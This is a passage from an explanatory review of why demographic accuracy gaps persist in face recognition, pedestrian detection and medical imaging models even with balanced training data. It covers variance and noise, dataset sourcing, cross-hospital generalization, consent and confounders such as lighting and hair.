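In the second row, their main example, raising the African share from 25% to 30% cut the variance by more than a third and left average accuracy unchanged. However, results vary erratically between similar mixes, and a mix with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2. A second network, trained with a plain softmax loss, did no better with the 30% mix than with the balanced one (11.0 against 10.9). The improvement was more consistent with a bigger skew. With 60% African faces, variance fell from 13.5 to 9.5 for the first network and from 10.9 to 7.2 for the second, and average accuracy rose slightly for both.

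Of all 89 mixes, the one in the last row gives the ArcFace network the most even accuracy across the four groups. But accuracy is lower for every group than with the balanced set, and most of the evenness comes from a drop of almost nine points on Caucasian faces.

In the third row, a network trained only on African faces had more even accuracy across groups than one trained on the balanced set, and higher average accuracy. It scored 71.1% on Asian faces, whereas a network trained only on Asian faces scored 66.0%. Evidently, the same number of photographs did not improve accuracy equally for every training group. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that faces fill more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs, which may be part of the reason. If so, the mistake is in premise 5, that the images of different groups are otherwise comparable. Kolla and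 Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, also concluded, from 16 training runs with different racial mixes, that a uniform mix does not guarantee even results and that image quality is crucial.

Datasets with the same number of images can differ in how many images they have of each person. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 10 photographs of each person and added 12,500 photographs to one racial category, either as five more of each existing person or as ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people raised accuracy much more than adding new people in all but one comparison. The researchers concluded that balance can contribute to even results but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them.

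### Bias, variance and noise

A general account of why gaps survive comes from Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*. Suppose a developer could train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. The models would not all give the same answer for a particular image, but there would be a majority answer. Chen and colleagues divide the error on a group into three parts:

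- Noise is the error that the best possible prediction would still make from the information available. If a benign and a malignant mole look identical in a photograph, no model can be right about both.
- Bias is the error that comes from a difference between the majority answer and the best possible one. It arises when the model is too simple or too constrained to fit the group. (In this context the word has nothing to do with prejudice.)
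- Variance is the error that comes from individual models departing from the majority answer because of the particular examples they were trained on.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

More images from the same source reduce variance, because the model depends less on which examples it happened to get. They don't reduce noise, and they reduce bias only if the developer also switches to a more flexible model. The error on a group therefore falls and then levels off at a floor made up of noise and bias, which is δ_g in Rolf and colleagues' equation. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) splits the error of image classifiers into the same three parts.

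In an invented example, the error on each group is its floor plus 1/√n, where n is the number of images of that group. The floor is 1% for group A and 3% for group B.

| Images of each group | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 13% |
| 2,500 | 3% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 3.1% |

The first few thousand images greatly reduce error for both groups, but going from 10,000 to a million lowers it by less than one percentage point. The gap between the groups stays at two points, while the ratio grows. B's error rate is twice A's with 10,000 images each and nearly three times A's with a million. No number of images takes B below 3%, so B can never reach the 2% that A has with 10,000. If B has 10,000 images, the developer could make the error rates equal by cutting A to about 1,100, which would raise A's error to 4%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally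 that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both without new information or added bias or variance. Adding bias or variance makes the model worse than the best possible one for at least one group.

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on tables of figures and text, not images. In one, which used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the difference in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Chen and colleagues extrapolated from these results and estimated that unlimited data would still leave a difference of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. Another experiment, which predicted ratings from book reviews, suggested that the gap between male and female authors might vanish entirely with more reviews of books by the less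 represented gender. More data can therefore close the gap in some problems, where the error that would remain with unlimited data is the same for both groups and only the variance differs.

The split also suggests that a developer can reduce variance with more images, bias with a more flexible model, and noise with better information, such as a sharper photograph or a second view of the mole. But it is hard to tell which of them make up a gap. Chen and colleagues warn that noise and bias are hard to estimate when each example contains many numbers, as an image does, and that the floor is hard to estimate while the part of the error that shrinks with more data is still large. A developer planning a collection drive therefore often won't know where the floor is.

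### Equal averages and unequal tails

In face recognition, average similarity scores do not measure how often false matches occur. Most pairs of strangers score far below the threshold, and false matches come from the few pairs with unusually high scores, in the upper tail of the distribution.

Suppose that the scores of different-person pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 in each of two groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. The two curves would be hard to tell apart on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the FMR is about 2.3% in the first group and 3.5% in the second, or 1.5 times as high. With a threshold of 4, the rates are about 3 and 14 per 100,000, so the second group's FMR is just over four times the first's. With a threshold of 5, it is more than nine times as high. A small difference in spread therefore matters more at stricter thresholds,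 and real systems use strict ones.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that balancing the training data can improve the averages of these distributions but that the tail needs separate treatment. They measure unevenness in false matches with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every group has the same FMR and 1 if all the false matches fall on a single group. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the test set that Gwilliam and colleagues had used, a larger network trained on balanced data with ArcFace had more even accuracy across the four groups than a smaller one (a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 0.93), but its false matches were less even (a Gini coefficient of 0.88 instead of 0.64). This is a reason to be cautious about Gwilliam and colleagues' results too, because variance in accuracy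 is a poor guide to what happens at a strict threshold.

The method that Linghu and colleagues propose, DeSCon, changes the loss. ArcFace pulls the embedding of each training photograph towards a central point for that person and pushes it away from the central points of other people. A system in use has no such central points and compares photographs directly, so DeSCon adds a second loss that does the same. For a photograph a and another photograph p of the same person, the added loss is

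−log( e^(64 × sim(a, p)) / Σ e^(64 × sim(a, x)) )

where sim is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over the photographs x of the same person and a selection of strangers. The loss is small when a is much more similar to p than to any of the strangers. Because of the factor of 64, a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 counts about 600 times as much in the sum as one with a similarity of 0.4. Training therefore pushes hardest on the strangers most likely to cause a false match. In the version called DeSCon-Hard, the selection consists of the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

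On Racial Faces in the Wild, DeSCon-Hard lowered the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.64 to 0.58 with the smaller network and from 0.88 to 0.64 with the larger one, and the networks matched slightly more same-person pairs than before. These improvements are uncertain because the published coefficients move in steps that fit a total of only 11 false matches across the four groups. If that is the total, the first improvement could be a single false match that moved from one group to another. The coefficients on another test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild, don't show these steps, and they fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with the smaller network and from 0.64 to 0.34 with the larger. DeSCon-Hard also helped after training on an unbalanced dataset, where it reduced the coefficient from 0.82 to 0.66 on the same test. False matches remained far from equal across groups in every case.

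Balancing the training set had mixed results in the same experiments. For the smaller network with plain ArcFace, false matches were much more even across groups after balanced training than after unbalanced training on Balanced Faces in the Wild (0.44 against 0.82), but there was no difference on Racial Faces in the Wild. Balanced training made false non-matches less even on both benchmarks. The unbalanced dataset was also larger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

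### Balanced sets of synthetic faces

Developers can use image generators to produce as many faces of each group as they want, cheaply. Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, wrote prompts for every combination of seven age bands, four racial categories and two genders, and generated 200 faces for each of the 56 combinations. They used other generators to make more pictures of each invented person with different poses, lighting and expressions. They trained a face recognition network on these images and, for comparison, trained the same network on photographs of about 10,000 real people, without balancing the groups in the photographs.

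On Racial Faces in the Wild, the network trained on real photographs had an average accuracy of 85.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.03 points across the four groups. Among the networks trained on synthetic sets, the one with the most even accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.06 points, but its average accuracy was only 75.5%. The network trained on real photographs was more accurate for every group. Its lowest accuracy, 81.8% for African faces, was higher than the other network's highest, 77.2% for Caucasian faces.

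Balance alone does not explain the evenness either. Korshunov and colleagues gave the same prompts to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. With the same methods for producing further pictures, the faces from Flux led to a standard deviation of 2.25, twice that for Stable Diffusion, and to lower average accuracy. They suggest that Flux makes polished portraits, whereas Stable Diffusion's pictures look more like ordinary photographs. They recommend combining synthetic faces with real ones but did not test this.

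A newer dataset has the same strengths and weaknesses. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained one model to generate face embeddings for a chosen race, age and gender, and another to turn the embeddings into pictures. They trained a face recognition network on 500,000 of these pictures, showing 10,000 invented people, and compared it with networks trained on two earlier synthetic datasets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. For each network, they divided the FNMR of the worst-served racial group by the overall FNMR, with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%. A ratio of 1 would mean that no group did worse than the average. Averaged over five standard tests, the ratio was 1.10 for SynthFaces, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face. But mean accuracy was only 76.4% for SynthFaces, compared with 88.4% for HyperFace and 93.5% for Vec2Face. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the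 lower accuracy to an earlier stage of training, and add that a model trained on more balanced data may still do worse on established tests.

The low accuracy makes the ratio hard to interpret. A group's FNMR cannot exceed 100%, so a system that misses 80% of same-person pairs overall cannot have a ratio above 1.25, however unfair it is, while one that misses 5% could have a ratio of up to 20. Some of the apparent gain in evenness may therefore result from the network failing often on every group. The three networks also differed in size and number of training images. A fairer test would be to train the same network separately on balanced and unbalanced sets from the same generator until both versions reached similar accuracy.

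### The choice of network

If balanced data leaves a gap, part of the cause may lie in the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures on two gender-balanced datasets of celebrity faces. They varied the losses, learning rates and optimisers (the rules for adjusting the parameters), for a total of 355 training runs. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person. They measured the gap as the difference between the average counts for men and women.

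The gap varied widely between networks trained on the same images, and networks with low error did not always have a small gap. Among the reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between error and gap was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. Dooley and colleagues then ran an automated search through 729 variants of one architecture for networks with both low error and a small gap. On the larger dataset, they found a network with an error of 3.66% and a gap of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the best standard architecture. The networks they found also had smaller gaps than the standard ones on tests of race and age, which the search had not used.

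Dooley and colleagues' experiment shows that the architecture and training settings affect the size of a gap, but their conclusion that biases are inherent to the architectures themselves is too strong. The data could still matter, because images of men and women can differ in quality or hairstyle even when a dataset has equal numbers of each. They also point out that untrained networks with random parameters already show gaps like those of trained networks, which rules out training images as the only cause. But the test photographs could explain these gaps just as well, because even an untrained network will confuse members of one group more often if their pictures are more alike.

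Later work has not found an architecture that is fairer everywhere. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025) treats gaps as the combined result of the dataset, architecture and loss function. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) tested models that recognize facial expressions and found that a vision transformer (a network that relates all parts of an image to one another) was the most biased and networks with an older design were the least. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for software that detects photographs or masks held up to a camera instead of a real face. A transformer had a gap of 0.13 percentage points between African and East Asian people, compared with 0.75 for older methods. That transformer had already been trained on a large general collection of images. When the researchers trained a small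 transformer from scratch, its error rates differed between ethnic groups by a factor of 3.3, so the advantage probably came at least partly from the earlier training images.

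## How the choice of people and places leaves gaps

The number of images per group doesn't show which members of the group appear in them. A thousand photographs of women over 60 could be of a thousand pensioners from twenty countries or of a few dozen film stars at premieres, and a model trained on the film stars may do badly on the pensioners. Who ends up in a dataset depends largely on where its creators look for images and whose permission they need.

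### Where the images come from

Many face datasets consist of celebrities and politicians, because their pictures are plentiful and their details are easy to look up. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, warn that politicians may be older and actors more attractive than most people, and that professional photographers usually take the pictures. Children are also scarce in both professions. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a network to label faces male or female on CelebA, the celebrity photographs used in Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour experiment, and tested it on pictures from Twitter, news sites and web searches. It correctly labelled 90% of people in their thirties and forties but only 53% of children under ten, which is close to chance. A network trained mostly on Flickr photographs correctly labelled 83% of the same children, so the greater difficulty of telling gender from a small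 child's face does not fully explain the low score.

A keyword search for "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces or celebrities. Photo-sharing sites offer more everyday pictures, but only from people who upload them. *Diversity in Faces* (2019), which describes IBM's collection of a million Flickr faces, acknowledges that Flickr's users are a skewed group. People without internet access are missing, and so are families who keep their pictures private, which probably excludes many children.

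A developer that recruits and pays participants can seek out groups its data lacks and ask for their consent, as Sony AI did for its FHIBE test set. But this reaches only people who hear about the project, want the fee and trust the company. Children generally need a parent's signature, and some very old people can no longer give valid consent. The simplest rule is to accept only adults who can sign for themselves, which excludes all children and some of the very old.

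A hospital archive contains the people the hospital examined, so it misses those who could not reach or afford it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six public archives of chest X-rays. The table lists all but SIIM, which comes from Bethesda, like the NIH archive, and has nearly the same age profile.

| Archive | Place | Images | Under 18 | 80 and over | Black patients |
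|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 0% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 0% | 16.0% | 5.4% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 4.8% | 0.9% | no data |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 3.7% | 22.6% | no data |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 21.8% | 5.1% | no data |

The Boston and Stanford archives have no X-rays of children for a model to learn from, and the Bethesda archive has very few of people over 80. Where an archive has no data on race, nobody can check how well it covers racial groups. Yang and colleagues also used a skin collection and an eye collection, and excluded patients under 18 and over 80 from both because there were too few of them. Their tests on those collections therefore could not detect a performance gap for either age group.

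Privacy rules also remove some age information from archives. In the United States, hospitals can share images without each patient's permission once they remove identifying details. The standard checklist for removing these details merges all ages over 89 into one category, so a researcher cannot tell a patient of 90 from one of 100.

### Combinations that separate totals hide

A dataset of 500 light-skinned women and 500 dark-skinned men is balanced on gender and balanced on skin tone, yet it contains no dark-skinned women. This is possible because totals for single attributes put only loose limits on their combinations. If a share a of the people are women and a share b have dark skin, the share who are dark-skinned women can be anything from

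max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b)

If half the people in a dataset are women and half have dark skin, women with dark skin can make up anywhere from none to half of the dataset. They are certain to be included only if the two shares add up to more than 100%. For instance, if 60% are women and 60% have dark skin, at least 20% must be both.

If people were sampled at random from a population in which the two attributes are unrelated, the share with both would be close to a × b, or 25% in the balanced case. But collections are rarely random. A developer who took women from a Scandinavian fashion site and men from a West African football league would end up with something like the 500 and 500, with few dark-skinned women or light-skinned men. The developer would have to count every combination to find this gap, because the totals for each attribute would look balanced.

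Covering every combination of attributes soon requires a lot of data, because the number of combinations is the numbers of categories multiplied together. Two genders, seven racial groups and nine age bands make 126 combinations. Adding five levels of lighting makes 630.

### A dataset built for racial balance

FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo's dataset, has 126 combinations of gender, race and age. Its seven racial groups are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Most of its 108,501 faces come from YFCC-100M, a large public collection of Flickr images, and the rest come from sources such as Twitter and online newspapers.

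Kärkkäinen and Joo first labelled 7,125 faces from randomly chosen photographs and used them to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures. They then adjusted the number of images from each country so that white faces would not dominate. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe. This evened out the racial totals but also linked race to location, because the Black and Asian faces added late in the process came from other parts of the world.

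FairFace was originally meant to include Native Americans as one category and Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders as another. Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped both because they found very few examples, so the dataset is balanced only across the groups that had enough photos on Flickr.

The FairFace paper tests its dataset by training the same type of network on FairFace and on each of three older collections, then comparing how well each network labels gender in the pictures from Twitter, news sites and web searches. The table gives accuracy across the 14 combinations of race and gender. Of the older collections, UTKFace comes partly from web searches and LFWA+ from newspaper photographs.

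| Training set | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 94.4% | 87.3% | 99.1% |
| CelebA | 86.6% | 65.3% | 95.8% |
| UTKFace | 85.9% | 73.0% | 97.8% |
| LFWA+ | 76.6% | 43.2% | 98.8% |

The network trained on newspaper photographs classified only 43.2% of Black women correctly, while the FairFace network's lowest accuracy for any group was 87.3%, for East Asian men. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because a network trained on only 9,000 FairFace images was still more accurate overall than one trained on CelebA's 200,000 (92.6% against 87.0%). But racial mix may not explain all of it, because FairFace also has more ordinary snapshots and fewer professional portraits. Kärkkäinen and Joo did not train a network on an unbalanced sample of the same Flickr pictures, which would have isolated the effect of racial balance.

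The network's accuracy varied more between age bands (standard deviation 6.6 points) than between racial groups (3.0 points). *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's nine age bands into five and found the dataset uneven across race and age. Race had guided the collection, but nothing in the method ensured enough people of each age within each racial group, such as Middle Eastern people over 60.

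### Children, skin tone and night scenes

Street scenes are closer to a random sample, because a car's camera records whoever is on the pavement, but they still reflect the cities where the cars drive and the hours when people are out. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians' gender and age. Of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, only 591 were children. Only one collection, Berkeley's BDD100K, already had skin-tone labels, and the researchers did not add any to the European collections.

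On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults, and every detector did worse on children. They also missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. The paper's title refers to this 7.5-point gap, but nearly all of it came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The average gap across the other six was about 0.2 points.

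King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* named training collections with too few dark-skinned people as a major cause of the skin-tone gap. The study did not test this, because it used already trained detectors and did not vary their training images. Li and colleagues later revised the paper, renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and reported a skin-tone gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The original figure should therefore no longer be used as evidence that pedestrian detectors in general miss dark-skinned people more often.

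The gap for children remained, at 20.1 points in the revised version. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported that all 24 of the leading detectors of that time missed children more often than adults. A shortage of children in training images could contribute to the gap, but so could their smaller size. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to take up less of the image. When they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, the gap hardly changed. That doesn't rule out a shortage in training, because the number of adults in a test doesn't systematically affect the share of them that a detector misses. A better test would compare children with adults who appear equally small, in detectors trained with and without extra images of children.

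In the first version of the study, the average miss rate rose from 43.8% by day to 68.5% at night for children, and from 21.7% to 41.9% for adults. Detectors missed men and women at about the same rate by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for women. The revised paper also reports a significant gender gap at night. The night-time figures for children are based on only about 70 children. Some combinations of traits are even rarer. If skin tone were unrelated to age in BDD100K, its test images would include roughly two dozen dark-skinned children, too few for a reliable miss rate.

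More recent tests have not filled this gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could include far more pedestrians in their 2025 test because they sorted them by posture, which a program can work out from marked joints, rather than by age or skin tone, which a person has to judge. Pedestrians with straight arms made up about three-quarters of the total, yet the detectors missed them more often than those with bent arms, so being in the majority evidently did not guarantee better detection.

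Newer driving systems can detect a pedestrian and still fail to yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on whether a car should give way. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, yielded to 7% of pedestrians it described as "fair white" and to none it described as "dark". These rates are so low that the model performed poorly for everyone. Adding more pictures of dark-skinned pedestrians to a detector's training set would not necessarily correct this kind of decision.

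### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

The argument for wider collection assumes that the dataset resembles the place where the system will be used. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, as well as in their patients' demographics. In Yang and colleagues' data, 40% of the Boston X-rays were labelled "No Finding", compared with 10% of those from Stanford. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 20% of the Boston X-rays and 39% of the Stanford ones.

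Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images to recognise four labels: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and "No Finding". They measured how often each network labelled sick patients in different groups "No Finding". With ordinary training, this rate differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, although the two groups had similar shares of the archive.

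Two methods could close such gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy. One was the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues had used. The other, DANN, adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's embedding. The first network is trained to make that prediction fail, which makes it less likely to use signs of age or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

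Yang and colleagues then ran the Boston models on the other archives. Models with better overall performance in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, they calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gaps in Boston perfectly predicted the gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were below 0.5.

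Moving a model to a different hospital can open a gap between groups. A model trained at Stanford to recognise "No Finding" wrongly labelled sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Women made up 41% of the Stanford images, so a lack of coverage is an unlikely cause.

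A developer usually has to choose a model before testing it at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing across 42 combinations of archive, diagnosis and attribute. Models whose embeddings carried the least information about patients' groups had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. The evidence on race comes from only one outside archive, Stanford's, because the others had no race data.

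### Replies and attempts to fill the gaps

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, object that removing all information about a patient's group can create new gaps. If embeddings have the same distribution in both groups, the model must give a positive result to the same share of each. But suppose that 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an enlarged heart (invented figures). Equal shares of positive results must then be wrong for some patients. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares with the disease and e₀ and e₁ the model's error rates, then

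e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all of that could fall on one group. In a test on Dutch census records, removing group information raised the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31 and lowered the chance that the model ranked a positive case above a negative one from 90% to 71%. When embeddings were made alike only among people with the same target label, the gap was 3 points and the chance of a correct ranking was 89%.

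This doesn't refute Yang and colleagues, who had already warned that sex, for example, is medically relevant to breast cancer. Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known removal methods leave much of the information in place, and suspect that this is why earlier studies got good results. A method such as DANN may therefore help by weakening a shortcut, while complete removal would do harm. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that partial removal reduced the differences between age groups in how often illness was missed on chest X-rays. However, their test patients came from the same archive as the training patients, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at a new hospital.

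Repeating images of an under-represented group during training is a simpler remedy, but its effect may not carry over to images from other sources either. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested it on software that outlines the heart on MRI scans. Repetition narrowed the performance gap between ethnic groups on scans from the original collection. On scans from elsewhere, the model trained without repetition had no significant gap, and repetition brought no improvement. Cropping the scans to the heart improved results for both groups on these outside scans, probably because the two groups' images differed mainly outside the heart.

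Few developers would notice a performance gap that appeared at a new hospital. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software for fetal scans. Only 27 tested the software on images from a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy on those images fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared results by the mother's characteristics, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

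Some researchers generate medical images to make up for missing patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, reports that generated images raised one model's ranking score on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. This large gain was in overall performance, not in evenness between groups. In *FairGen* (2026), which aims directly at evenness, physicians chose between generated images by looking for specific anatomical features, and the image generator learned from their choices. The resulting models had competitive accuracy on three outside collections, but did better on some measures of fairness than on others. Because a generator learns from existing images, it can vary what the archive contains but has no direct evidence of how a disease looks in patients who never entered it.

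### Consent and who bears the risk

Filling gaps in a dataset with real images means using pictures of the people who are missing from it, and they may object. IBM, one of the companies in Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, published its Diversity in Faces collection in 2019 to give researchers a set of faces with coverage and balance. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), IBM labelled the collection's million Flickr photographs mostly automatically, recording skin colour, age, gender and measurements such as distances between parts of the face.

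The Flickr pictures had open licences, but photographers grant those licences, so they don't show that the people pictured agreed to anything. Some photographers and subjects protested that IBM had never asked them, and Illinois residents sued the company under a state law that requires businesses to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. The facial measurements that made the collection useful for studying diversity are close to what that law protects. FairFace relies on the same kind of permission, since Kärkkäinen and Joo selected photographs by licence.

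Another objection is that people may risk their privacy for a system that others will use against them. If police already search for members of one group more often, additional photographs of that group make the searches more effective. The usual reply is that the group will face the system anyway, and that better training data would protect innocent people from false matches. This is persuasive where the system is already in use, but much less so where poor accuracy keeps the authorities from adopting it. The objection is weak for a skin cancer check, because the people who supply images belong to the group that benefits. Consent therefore needs to cover how the images will be used as well as their collection.

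The privacy risk remains even if nobody publishes the images. Askari and Golnari tested whether an attacker could use a chest X-ray model's outputs to tell whether a patient was in its training data. They added either a simple or a more complex final stage to the same pretrained network. When comparing a training patient with an outsider, the attack rated the training patient as more likely to have been in the data 69% of the time with the simple stage and 91% with the complex one, although the two models were about equally good at diagnosis. A real attacker might struggle to reproduce this attack, which compared 200 models trained on different halves of the patients.

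Patients who were unusual for the archive were more exposed. How clearly the embeddings revealed a patient's age, sex or race made almost no difference to this risk, and erasing that information did not reduce it. Recruiting people whom an archive lacks could still put them at greater risk than other patients if their images are unlike the rest. Developers can reduce the risk with little downside by using a simpler final stage or training it for less time.

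## Differences in hair, pose, lighting and setting that equal counts leave

Two groups can supply equal numbers of images and still differ in how people wear their hair, turn their heads or catch the light. Statisticians call a feature a confounder if it differs between groups and also affects the outcome, which here is the error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a face recognition system fails to match 2% of same-person pairs in good light and 10% in poor light, whoever is in the picture. If 60% of group A's pairs are in good light but only 30% of group B's, the false non-match rates are

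group A: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

group B: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

The system works equally well for both groups in the same light, but group B's error rate is 2.4 points higher because more of its pairs are poorly lit. Comparing only well-lit pairs would remove the gap, but testing twice as many pairs from each group would not. More training images would narrow the gap only if they made the system better in poor light.

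A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that went along with the target label in the training images. The network in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment probably did this when it used gender to predict hair colour. Poor light hides part of a face from any model, but a shortcut exists only because of what a particular model learned. Better lighting can solve the first problem, while removing a shortcut usually takes training images in which the feature no longer predicts the label, or a training method that discourages its use.

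### Balanced people, unbalanced pictures

In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) examined two balanced test sets, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and DemogPairs, and a training set, BUPT-BalancedFace. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the average brightness of the images ranged from below 10 to above 220. The creators had not controlled head pose, and image quality varied widely.

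Wu and Bowyer built an alternative called BA-test from 177,227 photographs in VGGFace2. They kept faces turned no more than 20 degrees from the front, with moderate brightness and adequate scores from two programs that rate image quality. They left the counts unequal, with 3,631 white men but only 188 Black women. In a trial, they had drawn 200, 100 or 50 people from each group, and the distributions of similarity scores hardly changed, though the number of people does matter in a database search.

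They then set the threshold in each dataset to give white men a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000. The table shows how many times higher the other groups' rates were. Its middle column comes from a random sample of VGGFace2 photographs with the same number of people and images as BA-test.

| Group | BFW | Random VGGFace2 | BA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Black men | 16 | 6 | 5 |
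| Black women | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Indian men | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| Indian women | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| Asian men | 23 | 14 | 10 |
| Asian women | 53 | 27 | 16 |

The gaps are smaller in BA-test than in BFW, but for most groups, most of the improvement already appears with the random photographs. Selecting photographs for pose, brightness and quality made a clear difference for Asian women but almost none for Black women, whose false match rate (FMR) was still 30 times that of white men.

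Wu and Bowyer also made a harder test from 90 people in each of the eight groups and ran five face recognition systems on it. All five did worst on Asian women. On average, their match rate for same-person pairs was 15 percentage points lower for Asian women than for white men. The most accurate system matched 90.0% of pairs for Asian women and 98.8% for white men. The test doesn't justify Wu and Bowyer's conclusion that these gaps come from the models. They base it on the images being balanced in quality, but they appear to have drawn the photographs from the poorer half of each group's own images, which would not make quality equal across groups. They also had not matched hair or makeup in this test.

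### Hairstyles and the gender gap

On average, hair covers more of the face in women's photographs than in men's. Some men have beards and some are bald. A bearded man and a clean-shaven stranger look less alike than two clean-shaven strangers, so this variety lowers men's false match rate. In MORPH, the collection of police mugshots that Albiero and colleagues used, software detected facial hair in 90% of African American men's photographs and 70% of white men's.

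Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, tested how much of the gender gap these differences explain. They removed photographs of bald men and men with facial hair. For each woman's photograph they then found the man's photograph in which hair covered the most similar area, and kept the two only if the overlap exceeded 80% of the total area covered in either. They measured the gap by d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average scores of two groups in units of their typical spread:

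d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

The table gives d′ between men's and women's scores for pairs of different people. A d′ of 0 means the averages are equal. The two systems are a standard ArcFace network and a system trained on equal numbers of men and women, with as many photographs of the men as of the women.

| Test photographs | Standard, before matching | Standard, after | Gender-balanced, before | Gender-balanced, after |
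|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, African American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.410 | 0.085 |
| MORPH, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.287 | 0.113 |
| University of Notre Dame, white | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.204 | 0.023 |

Matching hair reduced the gap by 24% to 89%. When Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size, the gap stayed close to its original value, so the smaller sample does not explain the change. Balanced training did not consistently reduce the gap. The gender-balanced network had the larger gap in four of the six comparisons before matching, counting those for same-person pairs.

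The gap in same-person scores shrank even more, by 65% to 100%, but some of these results come from very few pairs. The matched African American set, for instance, had 2,127 photographs of 1,564 women, so most of the women appeared only once. A small d′ also does not guarantee similar false match rates, which depend on the upper tail of the scores.

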